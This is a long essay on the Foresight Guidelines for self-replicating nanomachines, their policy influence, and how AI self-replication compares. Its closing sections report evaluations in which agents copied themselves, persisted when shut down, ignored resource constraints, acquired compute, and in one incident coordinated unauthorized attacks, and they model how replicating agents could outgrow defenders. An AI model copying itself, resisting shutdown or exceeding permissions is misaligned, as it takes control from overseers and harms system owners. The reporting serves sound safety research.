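Phoenix and Drexler gave a good reason to think that manufacturers won't create a runaway replicator by accident, but they did not show that nobody will build one on purpose. Freitas and Merkle wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that free-ranging replicators might be "undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary" but that somebody could still build them, even though Merkle himself had invented convergent assembly. Inefficiency matters to a company with competitors, but it may not deter someone who wants to destroy things.

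Chris Phoenix told GiveWell, a charity research group, that gray goo would serve no practical purpose but that someone would probably try to make it anyway, according to the interview notes in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014).

In 2014, Phoenix was more worried about weapons that don't replicate, as he and Drexler had been in 2004. They had written that such weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment. One of Phoenix's examples was a mosquito-like machine that injects a deadly substance. It wouldn't need to digest leaves or carry instructions for building copies of itself, because a factory could make as many as its owner wanted.

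The nanofactory makes this danger worse, and fastening the fabricators in place does not reduce it. A factory that copies itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, which could all then switch to making weapons. Phoenix feared that a country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent it.

### A factory that asks permission

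Phoenix had already proposed a way to control what the factories make. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Mike Treder, the other founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described a personal nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. It would contact a central controller each time someone asked it to make something, and it would build only cryptographically signed designs from a central library. A doctor might be able to order medical tools that other people couldn't. The factory would also report attempts to take it apart, and it could permanently disable itself if disconnected from the network.

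Inventors would still have a lot of freedom. They could design products from ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms wide, some of which might contain a motor or a computer. The blocks would be too big to do chemistry one molecule at a time, so nobody could use them to design a new fabricator. Phoenix and Treder thought even children could safely invent things this way.

Phoenix and Treder also thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", which is hard to accept. They pointed out that the same cryptographic methods would soon be used to protect copyrighted files, and Kurzweil later cited the copying of music files as proof of how easily people defeat such protections. Breaking a factory's controls would have much worse consequences, as they knew. A person who broke into one factory could use it to make an unrestricted factory and then distribute copies.

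Phoenix and Treder also conceded that strict controls could defeat their own purpose. People who couldn't get the goods they wanted would turn to a black market in unrestricted factories. The two expected a second, independent development project to be far easier and far more dangerous than the first. They therefore wanted the first nanofactory to be widely available, so that fewer people would have a reason to develop their own.

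The Center's founders didn't favor a worldwide ban on private ownership of nanofactories either, telling Jamais Cascio (2006) in *Revolution in a Box* that it would be "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive". They added that outlawing unrestricted manufacturing without being able to prevent it would almost certainly be bad policy, but that governments would probably try it.

These problems arise because a permission system is an addition to the factory's design. Fastening fabricators in place and feeding them purified chemicals saves the manufacturer money and also improves safety. But a link to a central controller makes the factory less useful to its owner, who would have a reason to remove it.

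Phoenix and Drexler's argument therefore depends on the safe design also being cheaper and more productive. The Foresight Institute made the same connection in its 2004 press release, calling the factory approach "simpler, more efficient, and more obviously safe". If free-ranging replicators had been the cheaper way to make goods, manufacturers would have had a commercial reason to build them, and the Foresight group would have been asking developers to give up those savings.

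## Did anyone follow the guidelines, and did they make a difference?

The people who met in Monterey hoped that the organizations paying for nanotechnology research would endorse and adopt the guidelines. Zyvex, a company that wanted to build assemblers with limited abilities, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its president, James Von Ehr, thought that grant-making agencies, "even military ones", should refuse to fund advanced nanotechnology unless researchers pledged to follow the guidelines.

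Zyvex already had close ties to the guidelines. Freitas and Merkle both worked there and had helped with the text, and by 2003 Kurzweil was on its board. Zyvex also gave up nothing by endorsing them, because it had no replicator. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle name no other company that endorsed the guidelines. They do mention Egea Biosciences, which was engineering biological replicators and subscribed to a different and apparently much looser statement of principles. One example doesn't prove much, but it suggests that companies accept strict rules more easily for machines they can't build yet.

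When Jacobstein described the guidelines' history in 2006, he didn't name any funder that had adopted them. He conceded that "explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult". This isn't surprising, because a company selling carbon nanotubes would have been agreeing to rules for machines it didn't make and reminding its customers of gray goo.

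The drafters had also wanted to start a discussion that policy makers could use, and Jacobstein believed they had succeeded. Merkle attached the guidelines to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and Jacobstein discussed them in a talk at Stanford and several seminars at the Aspen Institute. But he didn't mention any company that had filled in his scorecards by 2006.

### What Congress ordered

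The guidelines had their clearest effect in Congress. In April 2003 Christine Peterson and Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee, and they later advised on the wording of amendments to a nanotechnology bill, H.R. 766. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the guidelines helped shape an amendment calling for the National Academy of Sciences to study "safe nanotechnology". The House passed the bill on May 7.

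The amendment listed seven subjects for the study. Five closely match concerns in the guidelines: self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies and the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development". The last phrase is almost a copy of the Foresight rule about restricting the technology to responsible developers. The other two subjects were devices to extend the human brain and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

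Freitas and Merkle reported in a footnote that the final law dropped all this and called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly". They quoted Reynolds, who thought such a study would be about as useful as one on whether integrated circuits were feasible, because researchers had already demonstrated self-assembling devices.

They were wrong about the law. Section 5(b) of the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) does require the self-assembly study they quoted. But the next subsection, 5(c), requires another study, on "the need for standards, guidelines, or strategies for ensuring the responsible development of nanotechnology". The first two items on its list are self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments.

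Congress removed the item on distributing molecular manufacturing, the only one about who should have the technology, but it also brought the study forward. The House would have allowed six years. The final law made the study part of a wider review of federal nanotechnology research, due by June 10, 2005, about eighteen months after the law took effect.

A small nonprofit had therefore helped get self-replicating nanomachines into a federal statute, which is a real achievement. But Congress had only ordered a study. The same law authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology at five agencies over four years. Congress could have tied rules to that funding, as the NIH had done for genetic engineering, but the section authorizing the money contains no condition like the pledge Von Ehr wanted.

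### What the committee studied

The job went to the National Research Council, the part of the National Academies that carries out studies for the government. Its committee knew what Congress had asked for, because the committee's *Statement of Task* repeats the whole list. Jacobstein had also discussed the guidelines at an Academies workshop on molecular manufacturing in February 2005, apparently the one the committee held that month to hear from experts.

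The committee published its review as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). In the chapter on responsible development, the committee says that its analysis "focused on current EHS research" (environment, health and safety) and that ethical and social concerns were not central to its deliberations.

Most of the evidence they discuss is about particles. Two research teams put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats, and both found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon dust. Studies of such engineered materials were scarce, with about one publication on their toxicity for every 100 on the ultrafine particles that people already encountered, such as carbon black. The committee also noted that the Environmental Protection Agency had to decide whether a familiar chemical legally counts as a new substance when its particles are small enough to behave differently.

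The committee did useful work on real hazards. But its focus on current research was bound to favor particles over self-replicating machines, because there were no such machines to study.

Congress asked the National Research Council committee only about self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure as they bump together. The committee found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices. It then went beyond its instructions and considered molecular manufacturing in a separate chapter, asking whether anyone could build complex systems with molecular precision.

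Simple self-assembly can't correct errors, so the chance of a defect rises with the number of parts until almost no finished product works. Drexler's machines were supposed to avoid this by controlling every step, but the committee thought their eventual speed, error rates and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached space but no one has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle much about whether Drexler's machines would work.

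The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute treated this as good news, under the headline *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The recommendation was fairly good for the research, but it gave regulators no reason to hurry. If nobody can predict what a machine will be able to do, officials can't tell whether they will need a rule for it in ten years or never.

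Congress asked for a one-time study of self-replicating machines, due in 2005, and never removed the request. According to the U.S. Code, lawmakers in January 2017 changed "triennial" to "quadrennial" throughout the relevant subsections, including the one on self-replicating machines.

### How the subject became toxic particles

By the time of the review, most government work on nanotechnology safety was about toxic particles. Clayton Teague, who directed the federal coordination office, told a National Research Council workshop in March 2005 that eleven agencies had set aside $38.5 million for research on environmental, health and safety effects, and another $42.6 million for ethical and legal issues and public communication.

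Research on self-replication also received some funding. In August 2003 the National Science Foundation announced $1.3 million for a University of South Carolina project that planned to examine "problems of self-replication, risk, and cascading effects" among other subjects. The researchers wanted to compare engineered replicators with natural ones and identify which of their risks could be quantified. The whole award was about a thirtieth of the $38.5 million.

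The emphasis on particles was reasonable because companies were already selling them, workers could inhale them, and toxicologists knew how to test them on animals. Government agencies also had laws they could try to apply. With replicators, officials had nothing to measure and nobody to inspect. A later Congressional Research Service primer, *Nanotechnology*, puts federal research funding at about $21.8 billion through 2016 and describes the risks as environmental, health and safety concerns.

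Jacobstein adapted to this change in version 6 of the guidelines, which begins with nanoparticles and their health risks before turning to molecular machinery. He also called toxicology an early priority. Forrest referred to this version at the Senate's roundtable on nanotechnology regulation in April 2006. By then the Foresight group, which had tried to set the agenda six years earlier, was partly following the regulators' agenda.

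Foresight also worked on technical standards. In July 2005 it joined the American advisory group to a new nanotechnology committee at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The committee had working groups on terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials. Forrest started in the measurement group but shifted most of his attention to terminology, where he hoped to protect Drexler's definition of "nanosystems". He also objected that the committee was distorting "top down" and "bottom up", terms that Foresight had first applied to nanotechnology in 1989.

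In *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, written around 2008, Forrest called the process of setting standards "glacial". After three years, ISO hadn't ratified a definition of nanotechnology. A law against autonomous replicators would need definitions, but working on them was far from persuading developers not to build replicators.

No seventh version of the guidelines seems to have appeared, although Christine invited comments "for the next version" when announcing version 6, and Jacobstein called the guidelines "a living document". The Foresight Institute still keeps the 2006 draft in its archive as the current version.

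### Too much about replication, and too soon

Rothblatt thought the guidelines were wrong to focus on self-replication. She said the drafters seemed to consider it unnecessary, uneconomic and therefore unlikely, yet nearly half of their rules dealt with it in some way. She suspected there might be an unstated plan behind this, in which developers could reassure a frightened public by giving up self-replicating machines and then build everything else without interference.

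The two positions are easier to reconcile than Rothblatt suggests. People write rules about unlikely events when the consequences would be terrible, and a rule against something useless is easy to follow. Her complaint is stronger if it is that the guidelines neglected other dangers, since they cover the non-replicating weapons that worried Phoenix and Drexler in much less detail than replicators.

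James Lewis, a molecular biologist who worked for Foresight and had put version 6 of the guidelines on its website, made a more basic criticism. In *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, a paper he prepared for a workshop in the virtual world Second Life, Lewis (2009) asked what nanotechnologists could learn from the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

Lewis called escaped self-replicating assemblers a "red herring". He argued that Asilomar had dealt with a technology that already existed. Biologists needed to show that they could use it safely and that the public could trust them to regulate themselves. Self-replicating nanotechnology was still a visionary proposal, probably decades away, and most scientists doubted it. None of the work researchers needed to do in the next decade depended on rules about escaped replicators.

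He was right about the following decade. But his argument shows only that the guidelines weren't urgent in 2009, not that they were a mistake. They delayed nobody's research and took up fairly few people's time. Lewis favored considering something like Asilomar once self-replicating nanotechnology was imminent, but researchers may disagree about when a breakthrough is close. By the time they agree, some may have investors and military customers who don't want a pause.

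Lewis also thought Asilomar was a poor model for handling a technology's wider effects. The biologists there had addressed laboratory safety but not broader questions about genetic engineering. Society later argued about genetically modified food and embryonic stem cells one at a time, with mixed results. For nanotechnology, Lewis was more concerned about mass unemployment, and that governments would also suppress dissent with the surveillance needed to catch replicators. The Foresight rules about replicators wouldn't help with either problem.

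### What the biologists had

Besides having NIH funding, the biologists were better placed than the Foresight group because they had experiments to regulate. Papers published in 1972 had shown how to cut almost any DNA molecule, and the Asilomar conference took place only three years later.

Because there were experiments to regulate, reviewers could read a protocol, ask which organism and genes it involved, and decide what precautions were necessary. As researchers gained experience, the NIH could also see which early fears were exaggerated and relax its rules.

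The Foresight group also revised its guidelines, but nobody had run an experiment to test whether the rules were too strict or too weak. Its biggest change, the 2004 rule against using self-replicating machines in manufacturing, came from a theoretical paper about factories. The paper's argument may be sound, but the NIH had evidence from experiments.

### Where molecular manufacturing stands

In September 2023 the Foresight Institute brought researchers to San Francisco to discuss how they might build molecular machines. Forrest took part, as did Peterson, who had been at Monterey. The institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) never mentions the guidelines. It proposes comparing designs by yield, error rate, speed, cost, heat and complexity, with no measure for safety.

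This may only mean that the participants had more immediate problems. Tad Hogg of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, who summarized the designs, wrote that Drexler's proposal to build by positioning individual atoms "remains unrealized several decades later". Most of the groups at the workshop had turned to larger building blocks, a few nanometers across, which chemists can design to stick only in the right places. These blocks don't have to be positioned as precisely, so machines could assemble them in liquid at room temperature.

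One group proposed a "molecular printer". The operator washes a solution of identical building blocks past a fine probe until one sticks to the tip. The probe carries the block to its place and holds it there until it bonds, while the operator flushes out the unused blocks. The probe then pulls away, and the operator sends in a solution of the next kind of block.

Building anything large this way would be very slow, because the printer adds one block at a time. The design would also be dependent, because a printer outside the laboratory would have no blocks and nobody to change the solutions. Its designers needed prefabricated blocks because building from raw atoms is so hard, and weren't trying to satisfy the Foresight rules.

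Another group suggested using a microscope tip to build a few productive nanomachines, which would then make others faster than the tip could. The Foresight Guidelines would matter more for this proposal, since the drafters were worried about machines multiplying by making other machines. But the group still had to work out how to make the blocks and how to tell when one had attached.

The most ambitious group wanted to build an artificial ribosome that would read instructions from one molecular chain while building another. The group wrote that its design was so speculative that it "cannot possibly work" and that it was using the design to identify the problems. It thought a system with some of a ribosome's basic functions would probably be possible within 30 years.

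The Ottawa experiments of May 2026 are the best recent progress on Drexler's original approach. At their success rate of about 93 percent, a machine that needed 100 successful transfers in a row, with no chance to repair a failure, would get through them about once in 900 tries:

(184 ÷ 197)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0011.

Better tools will raise the success rate, and repairs could make failures less serious. But the definition in GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* requires programmable manufacturing of objects large enough to see, and the experiments don't meet it yet. Carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and scanning microscopes don't meet it either.

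### Replicators that need their makers

Some scientists have tried to design or build simpler self-replicating systems, and their work is a better test of whether the guidelines had any influence. Around 2004, a focus group organized by the National Academies, including the chemist Ronald Breslow and the DNA-computing researcher Erik Winfree, met to plan one. The National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* describes their plan, which began with a strand of RNA that could copy other RNA. If the strand could copy its own sequence, it would be a replicator.

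David Bartel of MIT had already made an RNA molecule that could copy short strands, but it was too slow to copy anything as long as itself. It also could not read a copy that had folded up, so the group wanted to add a second enzyme to unfold some of the copies.

The group decided that its replicator wouldn't need a cell membrane. This made the design much simpler, but researchers would have to supply the energy and raw materials and keep out anything harmful, as a membrane would. The members noticed that such a replicator would be much less likely to survive outside the laboratory. They also considered replicators made from non-biological materials, for use in space, and pointed out that these would depend on ingredients that don't occur in nature.

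This is a vitamin architecture, though the group didn't call it that. The group also wanted safety assessments from the beginning, with self-regulation as the goal, and its instructions had specifically mentioned gray goo. Yet it didn't cite the Foresight Guidelines, which had been on the web for about four years. Some members may have read them, but they could have arrived at a dependent design on their own, because it was easier to build.

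Later experiments also relied on researchers to supply the materials for copying. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots, small swimming clusters of frog cells, could push loose cells together into heaps, some of which grew into new swimmers. The researchers had put the loose cells in the dish, and the copying died out after a few generations. At New York University, a team led by Paul Chaikin and Nadrian Seeman made small rafts of DNA that served as templates for more rafts. The team had to supply the DNA pieces and repeatedly change the temperature and light.

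All these systems depend on inputs from people, as the Foresight group wanted. But they would have needed those inputs even without the guidelines, so they are poor evidence that anyone was following the rules.

### A rule nobody has been able to break

Twenty-seven years after the Monterey workshop, there are no free-ranging self-replicating nanomachines, but this is not evidence that the voluntary guidelines worked. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so there would be none even if everyone had ignored the guidelines.

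Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise. To update the odds that the norm works, multiply them by

P(no replicators, if the norm works) ÷ P(no replicators, if it doesn't).

As long as the machines are impossible to build, the probability of seeing none is 1 whether or not the norm works, so their absence is not evidence either way. Someone who in 1999 gave the norm a 30 percent chance of working should, on this evidence alone, still give it 30 percent today.

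The norm might have worked earlier in the process, by discouraging people from trying to design free-ranging replicators, and so could be part of the reason none exist. There is little sign of this, though. Drexler had already switched to factories by 1992, seven years before the workshop. Research on molecular manufacturing also had little money and no proven experimental route, which would have held it back under any rules.

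The guidelines' effect on Congress is easier to establish. Without them, the 2003 law might not have mentioned self-replicating machines. But the committee that received the assignment concentrated on other risks, and no regulation of replicators resulted.

None of this shows that the guidelines would fail. Most nanotechnologists might well refuse to build a machine that could survive outdoors, especially since a factory would be more useful to them. But the guidelines can't be tested until someone knows how to build the dangerous machine and has a reason to want it.

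## How far does an AI that copies itself resemble a nanotechnology replicator?

Nobody has been able to test the Foresight rules on a real nanomachine, but researchers have been testing since 2023 whether language models can copy themselves. Jacobstein wrote his definition of an autonomous replicator for molecular machines. Applying it to AI is an inference, and whether an AI fits it depends on what counts as the machine.

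His definition requires a device to contain both the machinery and the instructions for building another like itself. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The model's weights and this software are the instructions, and the machinery is a computer, which the agent can rent or seize but can't build.

If the device includes the computer, no AI agent is an autonomous replicator, and none will be until an AI can run a chip factory and everything that supplies it. This reading is accurate but not very reassuring, because it also excludes viruses, which carry their instructions into a cell and use the cell's machinery to make more viruses.

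Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, similarly argues that an AI can rely on outside machines and still be a replicator. He considers the objection that a language model isn't self-sustaining because it depends on machines and code it didn't make, and replies that no known organism meets that standard. Humans need a mate and certain amino acids from food, and viruses need a host. Even von Neumann's self-reproducing automata depend on the rules of the grid they live in.

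Hintze asks whether a language model could count as alive, while the Foresight group asked whether a machine could spread. A replicator's dependence on other things matters more for the Foresight group's question, but only if somebody can withhold those things.

If the device is only the running software, the definition is easy to meet. Every computer can copy files and start programs, so an agent that can read its own weights has both of the required parts whenever it is running. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in eight minutes, about half the time Drexler allowed for his replicator to copy itself.

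But the copy also has to run, so *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) defines self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions, without human help. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, are stricter and count a new copy only if it can help make more copies. This requirement resembles Freitas and Merkle's fertility test.

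### Five abilities, translated

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology listed five abilities that a runaway replicator would need. Each has a counterpart in AI, though none matches exactly.

| Ability | Nanomachine outdoors | AI agent | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Drifts or flies to fresh material | Network access | The original stays where it is, and distance hardly matters |
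| Shell | Keeps out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals | Avoids detection and deletion | Sunlight doesn't change tactics, but human defenders do |
| Control | Carries a full plan and a computer to read it | Weights and the software around them | The agent can make new plans as it goes |
| Metabolism | Breaks down wood, wax or soil into feedstock | Turns money or stolen access into computing time | The computers are already finished, so there is nothing to digest |
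| Fabrication | Builds every part of a new machine | Copies files and starts them | The agent can't make chips, so each copy needs an existing computer |

The biggest difference is in the surroundings. Gray goo would have had to operate in a forest, where nothing is in the form a machine needs. An AI agent operates among computers that people have already built, powered and connected, many of them for rent. That environment is closer to Drexler's bottle of ready-made chemicals than to his biosphere.

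The other big difference is that an AI can plan. The nanotechnologists imagined machines that followed a fixed program, and Freitas and Merkle thought a replicator would be safer if it couldn't learn from its surroundings. An AI agent is useful because it can deal with surroundings its makers didn't foresee. If one method of getting a computer fails, it can try another.

### What the tests measured

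*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) gave an early definition of the danger. It defined an AI system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one that could make money, use it to get more computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself. Later tests covered some of these abilities.

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and three colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems could copy themselves. The result was new, since earlier tests had found no such ability and the task was about as complex as ones that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used. But the systems had been told to copy themselves and given everything they needed, so they didn't have to find money or a computer first. The "red line" in the title suggests an AI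 spreading outside human control, which is much harder. The same team later tested 32 systems and found that 11 could complete the copying.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to, as described in the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of cloud computers, answering requests from users. The researchers increased the load and told the agent to bring its waiting times back to a healthy level. They gave it an operations manual but didn't mention replication. They ran ten trials with each model.

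Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models started at least one copy of themselves in 0 percent of trials at 7 billion parameters, 40 percent at 32 billion and 100 percent at 72 billion. With Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the rate rose from 0 percent at 8 billion parameters to 70 percent at 70 billion and 80 percent at 405 billion.

The researchers concluded that within a family, larger models carry a higher risk of self-replication. This pattern does not hold between families. The newer Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters copied itself in 80 percent of trials, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, never did. With only ten trials per model, the difference between succeeding in none and in all of them is large enough to trust, but the rates in between are rough. A model that succeeds four times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

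A more serious problem is that adding copies was the sensible thing to do, since engineers routinely handle a surge of users by running more copies of a service. The cluster provided the spare computers and the permissions, and the agent could make a copy by giving the management software one standard command. In nanotechnology terms, the researchers supplied the metabolism and most of the fabrication, then measured whether the agent would start the copying.

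The test also included hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents reached these models over the internet, so a new copy of an agent contained no weights and sent its requests to the same provider as the original. These copies weren't complete replicas under the laboratory's definition, which requires copying the weights. They were more like broadcast machines, because they would stop working if the provider stopped responding.

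The number of unnecessary copies is more informative than the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial, but Qwen2.5-72B made more copies than it needed every time, 66 in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many. A developer who looked only at the success rates would think the two models equally risky.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main point. It comes from the same laboratory and uses the same load test, but adds a second scenario in which an outside process keeps shutting down copies of the agent's service. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication.

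Changing the scenario almost reversed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 had never made excess copies under heavy load, but it made them in 90 percent of trials when its service was being shut down. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 100 percent to zero. An AI agent's tendency to copy itself depends heavily on the situation, whereas a nanomachine's would be part of its design. A good result in one test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another.

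It is harder to say whether the agents were trying to survive. Zhang and colleagues describe the shutdowns as an existential threat, but they had told each agent that its main mission was to keep the service continuously available, so an agent that set up a new, separate service outside the one being shut down was following its instructions. They also scored a trial as complete only if the agent did this.

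The later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an agent that first increased the number of copies, but an outside process kept removing them. The agent then created a new service with the same software and settings. Whatever its motive, it detected that a method had failed and found a better one, which Drexler's replicator could not have done.

The laboratory also told some agents that they weren't allowed to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20 percent of trials, down from 90 percent. When the researchers added that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced, the figure rose to 30 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints, but the rise amounts to one more copy in ten trials. The large drop after the instruction is better evidence, and it is encouraging. But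 one Qwen3 model given the same instruction copied itself in 90 percent of trials.

### Copying and staying alive

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, broke self-replication into five small tasks. The easiest was to copy code within a folder. Others included starting a program that kept running on its own and placing a copy in a neighboring container, a walled-off section of the same computer. The eight models tested passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, or 65 percent. Three models passed all five tasks, and four passed only two.

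These tasks had little to do with copying a model. The containers had about one gigabyte of disk space, enough for roughly half a billion parameters at two bytes each, so a large model's weights couldn't have fit. The agents instead copied their supporting code or a harmless program. Raizada and colleagues also left out getting money and computers, which they consider central to the higher levels of risk, because these were too complex to simulate.

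The overall score is also hard to interpret because it combines success with speed, stealth and efficient use of the computer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it passed two tasks and Gemini passed five.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of the sequence. The tests include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

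The models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on a new computer and keeping access to it. This is nearly the opposite of the nanotechnology case, where metabolism was probably the hardest ability to build. An AI agent can get these resources from an economy that people have already made easy to use. Staying on a computer whose owner may notice it is harder, and this ability corresponds to the replicator's shell.

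These figures also overstate what the models could do outside a laboratory. AISI uses simplified versions of real tasks, and a real attempt would have to get through many steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try. By December 2025, the institute had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

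*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported in May 2026 that AI agents carried out the whole process across several machines in tests.

In October, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models small enough to run on cheap household devices, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could already do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after.

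KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps, and that simplification matters here too. But the direction of the evidence is clear. In 2024 the debate was about whether a model could copy itself when it already had everything it needed, and by late 2026 it was about how small and cheap the computer could be.

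### A vitamin that anyone can buy

Computer chips seem at first to be a good "vitamin" for AI, because an AI agent can't run without them and making them takes some of the most complicated factories in the world. An AI that escaped into a world without computers would be as helpless as an assembler that needs tin and has none.

The Foresight rule of 2004 required the missing input to be "available only where deliberately provided". Cloud companies provide chips deliberately, but to almost anyone who pays. Chips are also a weak safeguard by Freitas and Merkle's measure of availability, since computers are in nearly every home and office. They are like the motors in a RepRap printer, which the printer's owner can easily order.

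The safeguard then depends on whether an AI agent can pay for the resources it uses. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) finds that an agent could support itself only if its expected income covered its computing, storage and transaction costs. The agent would also have trouble opening a bank account because it isn't a legal person, so in practice it would depend on companies that accept cryptocurrency.

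These costs limit self-copying. Hintze estimates that renting one high-end chip for two days costs $100 to $200. An agent that needed eight such chips would have to earn at least $400 a day to keep running, and at least $800 to keep a copy running too. An agent that couldn't find enough paying work would shut down when its money ran out.

Software may not need to be very intelligent to pay for its own computers. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes agents that rent servers with Bitcoin. A person starts the first agent, and each new one follows economic settings inherited from its parent. The researchers ran the software on a replica of the Bitcoin network and the server market before any full release, so the test doesn't show that it can survive on the real market. But the software was designed to buy the input it lacks, an option the nanotechnologists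 hardly considered. A nanotechnology replicator in a forest would have no way to buy tin compounds there.

An AI could steal computing power instead of paying for it. Crawley and Tanaka point out that criminals already break into other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, and a misaligned AI could use stolen computing power to run more agents.

Model size also matters. The largest models need many specialized chips close together, and these are still fairly scarce. Hintze thinks their cost would make secret copying of a current large model easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve. Smaller models can run on much more common chips. In one of Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. The need for chips therefore still partly limits copying by the strongest models, as a required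 "vitamin" would limit a nanotechnology replicator, but it hardly limits copying by small ones.

Even if chips are freely available, their number limits how many copies can exist, because an AI agent can't turn trees or soil into more chips. Gray goo would have run out of material only after consuming the carbon in living things, while an AI would have to stop copying itself once it had filled every suitable computer. It could do terrible harm before then, but through its actions rather than the copying, which uses only computing power and electricity.

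### When does a population grow?

The gray goo calculations mostly asked how fast replicators could multiply if nothing stopped them. AI copies would face losses from the start, because accounts run out of money and owners find and remove intruders. Crawley and Tanaka describe this with a simple equation:

τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

Here *N* is the number of active agents, *τ* is the average time an attempt to add agents takes, and *q* is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds. Each success adds *κ* agents on average, and a fraction *μ* of all agents disappears during each attempt. The population grows only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

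Suppose that each success adds two agents and that one agent in ten disappears per round. The population will grow if more than 5 percent of attempts succeed. If defenders remove half of the agents each round, growth requires a success rate above 25 percent. Defenders can therefore shrink the population without making copying impossible, as long as they remove agents faster than new ones appear.

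If agents cooperate on each attempt to copy themselves, a larger group may be more likely to succeed. There can then be a critical size below which a group dies out and above which it grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this pattern the strong Allee effect and see it in animals that survive better in groups. A test on ten agents might therefore show no danger even though a thousand of the same agents could spread.

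Large groups of agents already exist. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematics problem. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used an internal message board to share security weaknesses and coordinate unauthorized attacks on outside systems. Unlike nanomachines, a group like this could grow without copying anything, by recruiting AI systems that are already running.

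The critical size depends on the model's assumptions. Crawley and Tanaka assume that computers never become scarce and that each agent's chance of being removed stays the same as the group grows. But a bigger group might be easier to notice, which could cancel the benefit of cooperation. Crawley and Tanaka present the equations as a framework for experiments and don't claim to predict what real AI populations will do.

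The likely speed of copying is more comforting. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. If it took three days, one copy would need about two months to become a million, while Drexler's replicator would have needed under six hours. But they also note that no one could shut down such a population from a central point.

### Exact copies that can still change

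The Foresight group wanted replicators' plans to be encrypted because it worried that the machines might evolve. This problem is already mostly solved for an AI that copies its own weights, because computers copy files exactly. Hintze concludes that such a model replicates but can't evolve, since natural selection has no variation to act on.

Hintze also built language models that did vary. In one experiment, tiny models carried instructions for changing their own weights slightly each time they were copied. At the highest rate of change, most populations died out because the changes broke the copying instructions. Twelve populations survived because their models stopped changing, so natural selection had produced the error-free copying that the Foresight group wanted engineers to design. In nearly every surviving model, a small error had turned the rest of the mutation instruction into a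 comment, which is text that the computer ignores.

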